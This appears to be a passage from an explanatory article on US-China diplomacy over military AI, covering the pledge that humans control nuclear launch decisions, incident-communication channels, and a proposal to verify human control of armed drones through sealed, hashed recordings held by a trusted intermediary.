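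The understanding resembles an earlier one in form. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That pledge took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Foreign inspectors cannot check it either, because neither country would open its nuclear command system to them. But the pledge covers only one decision, and both governments have strong reasons of their own to keep people in charge of it. They lack the same reasons to keep people in charge of drones, which armies want to keep fighting after losing contact with their operators.

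The public promise may still be useful, because it gives officers an argument against handing more decisions to software and gives journalists and legislators something to ask about. Neither government seems eager to go much further. Both declined to join a declaration at an international summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking opposite positions on global rules.

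They had accepted more practical steps in September, when the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a drone attacked a ship, one side could use such a channel to ask whether a person had ordered the attack. The other could answer within minutes, but it would have no evidence to support its answer.

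Sealed records could supply some of that backing, and Altmann suggests that states use them to build confidence before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was genuine. Washington and Beijing could begin with one type of armed drone and a few recordings a year. They would first need an intermediary that both trusted, and Beijing would have reason to be suspicious because the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.
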